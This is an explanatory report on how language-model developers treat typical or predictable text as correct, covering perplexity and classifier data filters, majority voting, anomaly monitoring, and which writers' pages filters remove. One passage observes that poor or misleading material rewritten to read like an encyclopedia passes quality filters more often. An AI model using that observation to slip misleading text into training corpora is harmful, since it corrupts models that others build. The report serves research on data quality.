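# When typical outputs are treated as correct: likelihood, rarity and error in training and monitoring language models

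## What typicality measures, and when it is evidence of correctness

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns them from a large body of writing and produces new text by drawing likely continuations one piece at a time. Before training on web pages, developers score them by how predictable the wording is. They also sample several answers to a question and keep the most frequent, and they monitor a running system for behaviour that differs from its past behaviour. In each case, they treat what is common or predictable as good, true or safe.

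Common answers can be wrong. A popular riddle offers three doors: behind the first is a room on fire, behind the second an assassin, and behind the third a lion that has not eaten in three years. The third door is safest because the lion has starved. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the wording so that the first door opens on an empty room and the lion has gone only three days without food. The first door is now the right answer, and the third is dangerous because the lion is still alive. They wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to nine language models, none of them in an extended-reasoning mode. The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. Human participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. The better a model could recite an original riddle from its opening words, the more often it solved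 that riddle and failed the altered version.

Fascendini and colleagues raise a decent defence of the models, which is that assuming a trick is statistically sound if nearly every riddle-shaped question in the training text needs one. They reply that the models still did not check whether the question at hand needed one. The size of the problem also varies widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 91% of the altered riddles right and Claude Opus 4.6 about 30%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar fall in accuracy, of more than 20% on average, when famous probability puzzles are disguised, and the models that did not write out their reasoning did worst.

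This report examines the assumption that an item is more likely to be correct if it is common or predictable. The assumption often holds, but we need a few definitions to say when.

### Log-likelihood, perplexity and the reference distribution

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to the tokens in it. The logarithm of this product, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, is called the log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text is under the model.

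Take the sentence "The patient was afebrile" (without fever), treat each word as one token, and suppose that two models, one trained on hospital notes and one on newspapers, give it these invented probabilities:

| | Hospital-notes model | Newspaper model |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| patient | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| was | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| afebrile | 1/16 | 1/4,096 |
| Whole sentence | 1/256 | 1/65,536 |
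| Log-likelihood | −5.55 | −11.09 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 16 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × log-likelihood ), where N is the number of tokens.

For the hospital-notes model, 5.55 divided by 4 is 1.39, and e to the power 1.39 is 4, so the sentence is as hard to predict as a series of draws from four equally likely tokens. Under the newspaper model, one unfamiliar word quadruples this figure. The patient's temperature is the same in both columns, and only the reference distribution differs. A reference distribution is the text, model or record of past behaviour against which an item counts as common or rare. Typicality, in the broad sense, is how probable or central an item is under a stated reference distribution, so the word has no definite meaning without one.

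Dividing by N, the number of tokens, matters because every extra token lowers the log-likelihood, so raw scores favour short texts. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many solutions to school arithmetic problems from one model and added up the probabilities of the solutions that reached each final answer. The answer with the highest total was right 59.9% of the time with raw probabilities and 74.1% with per-token averages.

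An answer can be typical of language models without being the most common word in human writing, even though the two standards seem close. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 language models in 96 categories, such as a mountain or a Greek god. The models converged heavily, and Everest made up 96% of the mountain answers. Yet if the answers in each category are ranked by how often they appear in ordinary text, the models' most common answer comes first in only 14 of the 96 categories.

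### The likeliest output, the typical set and the average

People use "typical" to mean three different things. An example that shows how they differ is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

The mode is the single most probable outcome, but it can still be very unlikely to occur. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is flipped 100 times, the mode is 100 heads in a row, which has probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they make up 13% of all runs. About 94% of runs contain between five and fifteen tails.

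Information theory has a name for the sequences that do turn up. The information content of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the average information content. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) defines the typical set as the sequences whose information content per step lies within a small margin ε of the entropy per step, H:

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log p(x) ≤ H + ε

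For this coin, H is 0.47 bits per toss. A run with ten tails carries exactly H bits per toss. The run of all heads carries 0.15 bits per toss, so it is too probable to be in the typical set for any small ε. As N grows, the typical set contains nearly all the probability.

The same gap appears in language. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, note that a translation model's most probable output is often the empty string. In their experiment, people rated stories and summaries that models generated using several methods. Text whose information content was within one standard deviation of the model's entropy scored higher than text outside that band, and the worst-rated text tended to be too predictable. Quality rose with probability up to a point and then fell. The story ratings covered fluency and naturalness, not truth, and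 Meister and colleagues note that the formal theory of typical sets does not strictly apply to these models.

For short factual answers, the mode is much more useful. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that a mode is typical when the entropy is extremely low, as when a model gives the same answer almost every time. It also matters whether one takes the mode over whole solutions or only final answers. A maths problem may have thousands of written solutions, each very improbable, that end in the same number. A vote among sampled answers estimates the most likely number, regardless of which solution led to it.

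Closeness to an average is different again. The position-by-position average of the coin sequences is 0.9 of a head at every toss, which no coin can produce. Data with many dimensions behave similarly. *StressDream* (2026) explains that if a point has D coordinates, each drawn from a standard bell curve, samples gather on a thin shell about √D from the centre. With 10,000 coordinates, the distance is about 100. The centre is both the average and the point of highest density, but practically no sample falls near it. A score that measures distance from the average would therefore rank the centre as most normal, even though it is unlike any real case.

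### When typicality supports correctness

Call an item typical if its score passes some threshold. Bayes's rule gives the odds that a typical item is correct:

P(correct | typical) / P(wrong | typical) = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [P(typical | correct) / P(typical | wrong)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio. Typicality is evidence of correctness exactly when this ratio is above one, that is, when P(typical | correct) exceeds P(typical | wrong). Suppose half the candidates are correct, and 80% of the correct ones are typical, compared with 20% of the wrong ones. The ratio is four, so learning that a candidate is typical moves the odds that it is correct from 1:1 to 4:1. If the ratio is one, typicality gives no information about correctness, and if it is below one, a typical candidate is less likely to be correct than a candidate picked at random. Even when the ratio is high, a typical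 candidate can still be more likely wrong than correct. If only one candidate in ten is correct, the same ratio of four gives odds of 4:9, and a typical candidate is wrong 69% of the time.

The main reason to expect a ratio above one is that correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument about witnesses in 1946, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts. If unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because each could have told a vast number of different false stories. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to language models, hypothesizing that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more than incorrect ones do.

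The arithmetic is short. Draw two independent answers to one question. Each is right with probability p, and two wrong answers coincide with probability c. If the first answer is right, the second matches it with probability p. If the first is wrong, the second matches it with probability (1 − p)c. The likelihood ratio for a match is therefore

p / [(1 − p)c].

If p is 0.3 and wrong answers scatter evenly over 100 values, c is 0.01 and the ratio is about 43. An answer that both draws agree on is then right 95% of the time, although a single draw is right only 30% of the time. If c is 0.5 instead, the ratio drops to 0.86 and the agreed answer is right 27% of the time, slightly less often than a single draw.

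The value of c therefore matters a lot, and it can be large. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured it on Qwen3, an open model that runs with or without a written chain of reasoning. On a set of 500 maths problems, the smaller version's wrong answers coincided 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it, averaged over problems where the model erred at least twice in eight attempts. The figure was higher with reasoning in all ten of the paper's comparisons. Reasoning also made the model wrong less often, which roughly offset this effect, so voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it.

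Treating the most common answer as correct generally works when questions have definite answers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found that the most frequent of 16 sampled answers was right 78.4% of the time on 150 competition problems. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the less frequent answers in 43% of cases.

Agreement among independent samples can strengthen the evidence each one provides, but if each provides none, no number of samples will change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a proof by Erik Olsson that if reports are independent given the facts, and each report alone leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, then any two of them together also leave it unchanged. On the standard reading of independence, this contradicts Laurence BonJour's earlier argument that independent agreement could establish a claim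 even when the individual reports have no credibility of their own.

The condition fails when models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random errors, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that this rate was 87% on questions of Colombian law. Agreement among different companies' models is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if they erred at random.

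The condition also fails when the reference distribution under-represents some of the correct items, and an overall figure can hide this failure. Suppose half of 1,000 documents are good, and 100 of the 1,000 are in a dialect that the reference text barely contains. In the standard variety, a score marks 396 of the 450 good documents and 95 of the 450 bad ones as typical. In the dialect, it marks 5 of the 50 good documents and 5 of the 50 bad ones as typical. The likelihood ratio over the whole collection is about four, so the score looks useful as a filter. But the ratio within the dialect is one, which means the score can't help separate good documents from bad ones there, and a filter that keeps only typical documents discards 45 of the 50 good ones.

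Whether a higher score indicates correctness or error can also depend on the setting. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, one of them the log-probability of the answer token. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher log-probability counted towards correctness with reasoning off and towards error with reasoning on, although the weights were identical. In the larger model, the direction did not change.

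### Where typicality enters as developers build a model

Developers first filter the web pages they gather, discarding those they judge poor. In one influential method, *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) trained a small model on Wikipedia and used its perplexity on each page as a quality score, so Wikipedia served as the reference distribution.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the rest of a text by adjusting its parameters to raise the text's log-likelihood. Typicality is the stated goal at this stage, and the resulting base model reflects how often people write things, whether or not they are true.

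Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Their habits, such as a preference for familiar wording, can affect their choices.

A reward model turns the comparisons into a score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)]

The prediction depends only on the difference in scores. Equal scores imply an even split, and a one-point lead implies that A wins 73% of comparisons. Developers fit r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A response that 70% of raters prefer therefore ends up about 0.85 points ahead, whether the other 30% were careless or knew something the majority did not.

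The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, state the standard objective, in which π is the model in training and π_ref the reference:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The expectation E is over prompts x and responses y that π produces. The KL term (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those responses, and β sets its weight. The penalty is useful because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything its raters saw, and without a penalty training can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Its drawback is that a response with low probability under the reference model needs a higher reward than a more probable response to become equally likely.

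Once the model is in use, a developer may sample several answers and return the most frequent one (a majority vote). Alternatively, the developer may use a verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, which checks an answer regardless of how many samples share it.

Monitoring uses rarity as a warning. A monitor gives each case an anomaly score, which measures how far it is from a reference set of normal cases, and sends cases with high scores to a person or another program. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) bases such a test on the typical set, so the test can flag inputs for being too predictable as well as too surprising. How strongly an unusual case suggests harm depends on the likelihood ratio P(unusual | harmful) / P(unusual | harmless), which is lower when harmful behaviour is already common in the reference set.

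## Filtering training text by perplexity or by resemblance to a model corpus

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of roughly three billion web pages every month. Many of these pages are spam, menus or lists of keywords. There are too many pages to review by hand, so developers need a quality score that takes little computation, such as a page's similarity to a trusted body of writing.

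### CCNet and the Wikipedia score

CCNet, which Wenzek and colleagues built at Facebook AI, turns a snapshot into sorted text in four steps.

1. **Remove duplicates.** The program converts each paragraph to lower case, replaces digits with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and computes a short code from what is left. Paragraphs with the same code count as copies, and the program deletes the repeats. Duplicates make up 70% of the text, including many navigation menus and cookie warnings.
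2. **Identify the language.** A classifier scores each page against 176 languages. If no language scores above 0.5, the program discards the page.
3. **Score the text.** The program calculates each page's perplexity under the Wikipedia model. Wenzek and colleagues trained a separate one for each of 48 languages. All are 5-gram models, which predict each token from the four before it, using counts of short sequences.
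4. **Split into thirds.** Within each language, the program sorts pages from lowest to highest perplexity and divides them into a head, a middle and a tail of equal size.

The cutoffs differ by language because the Wikipedias differ in size. The English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one, and Wenzek and colleagues suspected that such gaps affect the scores more than real differences in quality do. With separate cutoffs, a third of each language's pages land in the head, however good or bad they are.

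To check the score, they trained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) on each third and tested them on analogies. The English vectors scored 77.9 on the head, 74.2 on the middle and 62.0 on the tail. The drop from middle to tail is more than three times the drop from head to middle, so in English the score was better at finding bad text than the best text. The Polish vectors scored 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9, and the two drops were about equal.

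They also trained versions of BERT, an early language model, on either Wikipedia or the head of the crawl (the pages chosen for their resemblance to Wikipedia). On a reasoning task in four languages, the versions trained on the crawl scored 3.3 points higher on average. In Urdu, the crawl had about twenty times as much text as Wikipedia, which could account for the gain there. In English, the amounts were similar and the version trained on the crawl still scored higher, 85.0 to 82.8.

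Wenzek and colleagues also found valid writing in the high-perplexity tail, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, because its vocabulary is far from Wikipedia's. They therefore published the scores but didn't use them to delete anything. Later projects did delete high-perplexity pages, which disadvantages some groups of writers more than others.

### Whether the most predictable text is the best

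Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested whether the lowest-perplexity pages make the best training text, as they would if low perplexity meant high quality. They took 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl, already cleaned with simple rules, and ranked the text by its perplexity under a reference model. They then kept the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection.

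Training on text from the middle of the perplexity range worked best. When the largest reference model ranked the text, training on the middle 50% improved perplexity on held-out text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. Training on the lowest-perplexity text worked worst, and the results were even worse when a larger model ranked the text.

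These gains are small, and perplexity on held-out pages from the same crawl is itself a measure of typicality. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used 33 question-answering tasks instead. They trained a small reference model on a sample of a corpus, scored the rest of that corpus with it, kept half, and trained a model with a billion parameters on that half. They did this for two corpora. The Pile combines 22 sources, and only 16% of it is general web text, while Dolma is 81% Common Crawl. The table gives average accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero:

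| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The most predictable half was the worst choice for both corpora, but the best choice differed. Keeping the middle half worked best on Dolma, but on the Pile it was slightly worse than no filtering. Ankner and colleagues also found that the best filters made perplexity on held-out text worse. On the Pile it rose from 7.83 to 8.51 while accuracy improved, so a developer who judged the filter by perplexity alone would have rejected it.

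Keeping the surprising half of the Pile nearly doubled the share of general web text, but cut the shares of code, physics and mathematics papers, and medical papers to a third or less of their original size. Some of this technical text is easy to predict because its form is regular. *DataMan* (2025) reports that a model trained on a random sample had a perplexity of 2.97 on code and 5.26 on papers from the ArXiv archive, against 11.1 on Common Crawl pages. A rule that removes predictable text will therefore remove a lot of working code. In Ankner and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model, the score on symbolic problems fell from 4.88 to 2.91, although the overall average rose.

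Very predictable text probably makes poor training material for two reasons. Repetition and boilerplate have low perplexity but carry little information. A model also learns little from text it can already predict, because it learns by correcting its predictions.

These results don't quite refute CCNet because, as Ankner and colleagues point out, what perplexity measures depends on what the reference model was trained on. It is closer to a measure of difficulty when the model was trained on the same corpus that is being filtered, and it measures resemblance to Wikipedia when the model was trained on Wikipedia. But Marion and colleagues also tried a reference model trained on Wikipedia. Its rankings were slightly more useful than those of a model trained on Common Crawl, but the best selection was still the middle 70%, which excludes the pages most like Wikipedia.

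### Counting words instead of predicting them

*Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) points out that perplexity is also a weak filter because a model's probabilities are least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data, which is the sort of text a filter has to judge. Repetitive noise can pass as valid writing. Small reference models, which developers use to save money, are likely to make the problem worse.

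The probability of a word in context depends on how common the word is overall and on how well it fits the words before it. Seo and colleagues drop the second part and keep only the first, which they call the token's prior:

prior of a token = its number of occurrences in the corpus / all tokens in the corpus

For each document, the filter computes the average of the log priors and the standard deviation of the priors, then discards the documents furthest from the corpus median on either measure. The idea comes from the linguistic observation that well-formed prose in a given language mixes grammatical words, such as "the" and "is", with content words in a fairly stable ratio. A page of line breaks has too high an average, a page of stray symbols has too low an average, and a bare list of nouns has the wrong spread.

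Seo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on half of a six-billion-token sample of Dolma. The average score over 20 benchmarks was 9.20 with their filter, 8.22 with a perplexity filter that, like theirs, removed text at both extremes, and 5.78 with random selection. Their filter took 15 minutes, while the perplexity filter took 216 GPU hours. On symbolic problems, however, random selection scored highest, with 13.22, compared with 11.13 for their filter and 7.91 for the perplexity filter. Dolma is mostly English web text with a little code, and both filters seem to have removed some of the code as noise.

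The new score still measures typicality, and one of Seo and colleagues' experiments shows how much it depends on the reference distribution. They mixed articles from the Chinese Wikipedia into the English corpus and flagged the 10% of documents with the most extreme averages. When the Chinese text amounted to 1% of the English text, the filter flagged nearly all of it. Above 20%, it flagged Chinese articles at about the rate expected by chance. Seo and colleagues count this as a strength, because a model can't learn Chinese from so little text. That is fair if the aim is to model English. But the articles were equally good at either proportion, so the score reflects what a model can learn from this particular mixture, not the quality of a page.

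Seo and colleagues' filter does cope well with rare terms in ordinary prose. They inserted invented technical words into 512-token passages from near the centre of the distribution. Eight insertions pushed only 9% of the passages out of the middle half of the distribution, and nine pushed out 33%. For comparison, a Wikipedia passage of that length repeats its article's title about once on average. The loss of code also has a simple remedy. When they added code to the text used for counting frequencies, the symbolic score rose from 11.13 to 12.22 and the overall average rose to 9.48.

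### Classifiers and their examples of good text

Developers have largely replaced perplexity with classifiers. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues describe the usual method in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026). The developer picks a positive set of trusted documents and a negative set, normally a sample of ordinary web pages. A program converts each document into a list of numbers, and a classifier learns from these numbers to tell the two sets apart. The classifier then estimates the probability that each page in the crawl came from the positive set, and the developer keeps the fraction of pages that score highest.

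OpenAI used a classifier of this kind for GPT-3 in 2020. It selected pages at random, weighted by score, rather than applying a fixed cutoff, so some low-scoring pages were kept. For its first LLaMA model, Meta used Wikipedia as the positive set. The public dataset DCLM took its positive examples from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from OpenHermes, a collection of artificial instructions and answers. Its negative examples came from RefinedWeb, a set of partly cleaned web pages.

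FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset, was filtered using scores instead of a pair of sets. A large language model scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learns to predict those scores. Pages scoring below 3 are usually removed. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM were made for English only. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes the approach's later spread to other languages, including one project that trained separate classifiers for 20 languages.

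A classifier does not rank pages as a perplexity filter would. Write p₊(x) for the probability of page x under the positive set and p₋(x) for its probability under the negative set. If the classifier is ideal and saw equal numbers of each, its score is

s(x) = p₊(x) / [p₊(x) + p₋(x)].

The classifier's ranking depends only on the ratio p₊(x) / p₋(x). For example, suppose page A has a probability of 8 under both the positive and negative sets, while page B has 2 under the positive set and 0.25 under the negative set (the numbers are invented and the units arbitrary). A filter based on likelihood under the positive set alone would rank A first, because A is four times as likely there. The classifier scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.89, because B is so rare on the ordinary web. A page can therefore score well because it is rare on the web, even if it is not very typical of the positive set.

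Both methods still treat closeness to a body of text that someone has chosen as a measure of quality, and neither checks whether the text is true. The classifier's ratio resembles the one that determines whether typicality is evidence of correctness, but it compares two collections rather than correct and wrong items. The two ratios would match only if everything in the positive set were good and everything in the negative set were bad, but the negative set is a sample of the web, which contains plenty of good writing.

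Seo and colleagues found errors of this kind when they trained a classifier on DCLM's sources and read the pages with the highest and lowest scores. Many pages that scored 0% were well written and resembled news articles, including one that listed companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some pages that scored 100% were nonsense, including a jumble of code fragments for matching dates. They attribute the low scores to news being common in RefinedWeb but rare among questions and answers, and the high scores to OpenHermes containing a lot of code and mathematics. Because these pages came from the extremes, they can't be used to estimate how often the classifier errs overall.

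### Why classifier filters raise benchmark scores

A common justification for these classifiers is that they find more text like the positive set, which developers would train on directly if it were large enough. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several positive sets and cutoffs. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well it predicted the positive set.

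Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but prediction of the positive set usually improved at first and then got worse. For two of the positive sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the positive set less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. This should not have happened if stricter filters were selecting text more like the positive set.

The ratio explains the result because it gives higher scores to pages that are unlike the web. A strict filter therefore selects pages that resemble only the part of the positive set least like ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one positive set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the closest to the ARC-Easy questions. When they used ARC-Easy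 as the positive set, prediction and accuracy improved together.

In another experiment, they used a first classifier to select a fifth of the web corpus, which was enough text to train a model on directly. That model reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with that fifth as its positive set and kept the top 1% of the web corpus. A model trained on this selection, with the same amount of training, reached 53.8%. The selection was better training data than the positive set it was chosen to resemble, as in the earlier CCNet result, where pages selected for looking like Wikipedia beat Wikipedia. Resemblance to the positive set therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

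They also proposed a test for whether one dataset is generally better than another. If it is, then after the same amount of training, a model trained on the better data should predict even the worse data more accurately than a model trained on the worse data does. This mostly held when they lowered quality by scrambling the order of tokens in some documents, but not across levels of the classifier's score. They conclude that the score captures style or subject more than general quality, and that filtering works mainly by removing bad text.

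Some of the benchmark gains may come from practice with the format of the tests, because the benchmarks use exam questions and DCLM's positive examples are also questions and answers.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

To test whether a page's style affects its score, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, 2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two others.

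The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers' averages rose by about 0.4. At the usual cutoff of 3, the rewriting moved roughly 6 to 7% of the documents from rejection to acceptance under FineWeb-Edu, and 5% and just over 7% under the other two classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sampled 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, and the average score rose in every area.

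Some of this increase may be justified, because a well-organised page is easier to learn from and the rewriting model may have changed some of the content despite its instructions. But at least some of it seems to come from the marks that the classifier learned to imitate. Three people marked each of 100 documents by the same written criteria as the large language model, and their marks averaged 0.77 points lower. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

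The experiment also implies that anyone who wants to get poor or misleading material into a training corpus can make it more likely to pass the filter by rewriting it to read like an encyclopedia.

### What filtering gains, and when it stops helping

Despite these faults, filters remove a lot of rubbish, and models trained on filtered text usually score better for the same amount of computation. CCNet's tail contained keyword lists as well as blog comments, and the outliers that Seo and colleagues inspected were mostly meaningless. In their comparison, filtering with a classifier trained on Wikipedia and books raised the average benchmark score from 5.78 to 7.09. Ankner and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered Pile matched one trained on the unfiltered Pile in 1.45 times fewer steps. *TBDFiltering* (2026), whose filter relies on quality ratings from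 a language model, reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection.

Filters also throw away usable text, and this matters more as developers use more computation for training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The RefinedWeb filter kept 13% of the tokens and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1%. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filters gave better results than no filtering throughout training. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave better results than all five filtered versions after enough training. The paper measured how well the models predicted three cleaned or educational collections,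 one of them FineWeb-Edu, so the test did not favour training on messy text.

They then deliberately added junk documents with their words in random order. These hurt the smallest model, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without them, except with the largest amount, where it was still improving when training stopped. They suggest that shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" together, and that a large enough model can use this association.

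The comparison depends on how scarce good text is. DCLM keeps 2.1% of a 670-million-token sample, which is only 14 million tokens, so a model has to train on them repeatedly. A filter is useful to a developer with more good text than it can process, because it determines what the model trains on first. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to about 10 billion tokens and saw the same pattern. Extrapolating to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text could give better results than filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 700 times what a trillion-parameter model needs to train on the crawl once.

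Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that some text could harm even a large model, such as false statements written to look exactly like good text. They did not find much such text in Common Crawl, but a filter that scores pages by how they read would not remove it.

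## Whose writing the filters remove

A filter that scores pages by how they read can favour some writers over others, because people write differently depending on where they live, what work they do and which variety of English they speak. This is hard to measure because web pages rarely include information about their authors. Researchers have instead used school addresses, website owners' descriptions of themselves, and a program that detects dialect. Their main studies cover only English.

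### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used to select web pages for GPT-3. They trained their version to distinguish books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted) from ordinary Common Crawl pages. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, and used the schools' addresses to match most of the newspapers to census and education data.

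Average scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. With the other factors held constant, each of these differences went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

- a county population that is 14 percentage points more urban
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students.

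These effects are small, but they add up. One school might be in an entirely rural county where 10% of adults have degrees, and another, four times as large, in an entirely urban county where 50% have degrees and homes cost four times as much. The fitted coefficients predict a gap of about 12 points between them. However, public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

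Subject matter had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of an article added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The comparison between schools did not control for subject, so differences in what students in different places write about may explain some of the gap.

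Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's score with three other standards to test whether it might favor well-resourced schools because they produce better writing.

For news, they scored 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores.

The essay data were 12,100 answers from the TOEFL, an exam for people learning English. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the exam question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 70 points higher than equally good essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experiences.

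For literature, they scored winners of the Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning nonfiction, and lower even than fan fiction.

These standards have their own biases, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge, but the news result is hard to dismiss. If reliable and unreliable outlets get the same scores, the likelihood ratio is about one, and a high score is no evidence that an article is true.

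### Topics, occupations and regions

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page, then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from the same site. Four filters were classifiers with different positive sets, one was CCNet's Wikipedia perplexity score, one applied fixed rules about features such as length and repetition, and four were language identifiers like the one in CCNet.

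For most of these filters, Lucy and colleagues calculated the effects of removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and of keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. A group whose pages scored like everyone else's would lose 10% of them in the first case and keep 10% in the second. Under the classifier modelled on GPT-3's, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and estate agents lost 23% when the bottom tenth was removed. News correspondents kept 38% of theirs when only the top tenth was kept. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five of the model-based quality filters.

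The perplexity score and one of the classifiers both used Wikipedia as their reference, but they removed different pages:

| | Wikipedia perplexity | Wikipedia classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Topics losing most when the bottom tenth goes | Fashion 24%, online stores 23%, equipment 21% | Cleaning services 22%, homes 20%, insurance 16% |
| Roles losing most when the bottom tenth goes | Jewellery designer 17%, lighting designer 16%, fashion designer 15% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20%, "momma" 20% |
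| Topics surviving most when only the top tenth stays | Law 24%, research and universities 20%, religion 19% | Research and universities 26%, film 25%, music 21% |

Across 50 topics, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.38. The perplexity ranking correlated much more strongly with a language identifier's ranking, at 0.86. Lucy and colleagues read pages from the topics that lost most and found that the low-scoring ones often listed product names and specifications, which don't look much like English sentences.

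The difference between a likelihood and a ratio probably explains the rest. A cleaning company or an insurer describes its services in ordinary sentences, which a model trained on Wikipedia can predict fairly well. But such wording is much more common on the web than in Wikipedia, so the classifier gives it a low score. If that is right, a perplexity filter mainly removes text that isn't prose, while a classifier also removes good prose on subjects that are less common in Wikipedia than on the web.

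Removal rates also varied by region. The fixed rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. One language identifier removed Eastern Asian pages at 2.4 times the rate of Northern European pages. Subject matter explains some of this, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a single low-scoring group about products and equipment. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, all four language identifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores. The identifiers made mistakes on the names of products, people and places, and some pages had Chinese or another language alongside the English. The true gap may be larger, because the study left out pages that a language identifier had already scored as unlikely to be English.

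Two findings don't fit the idea that filters simply favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. Organisations also did worse than individuals, although the researchers had expected them to do better because they can pay for editing. The fixed rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Within a given topic, nearly all the filters still removed organisations' pages more often.

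### African American Language in training corpora

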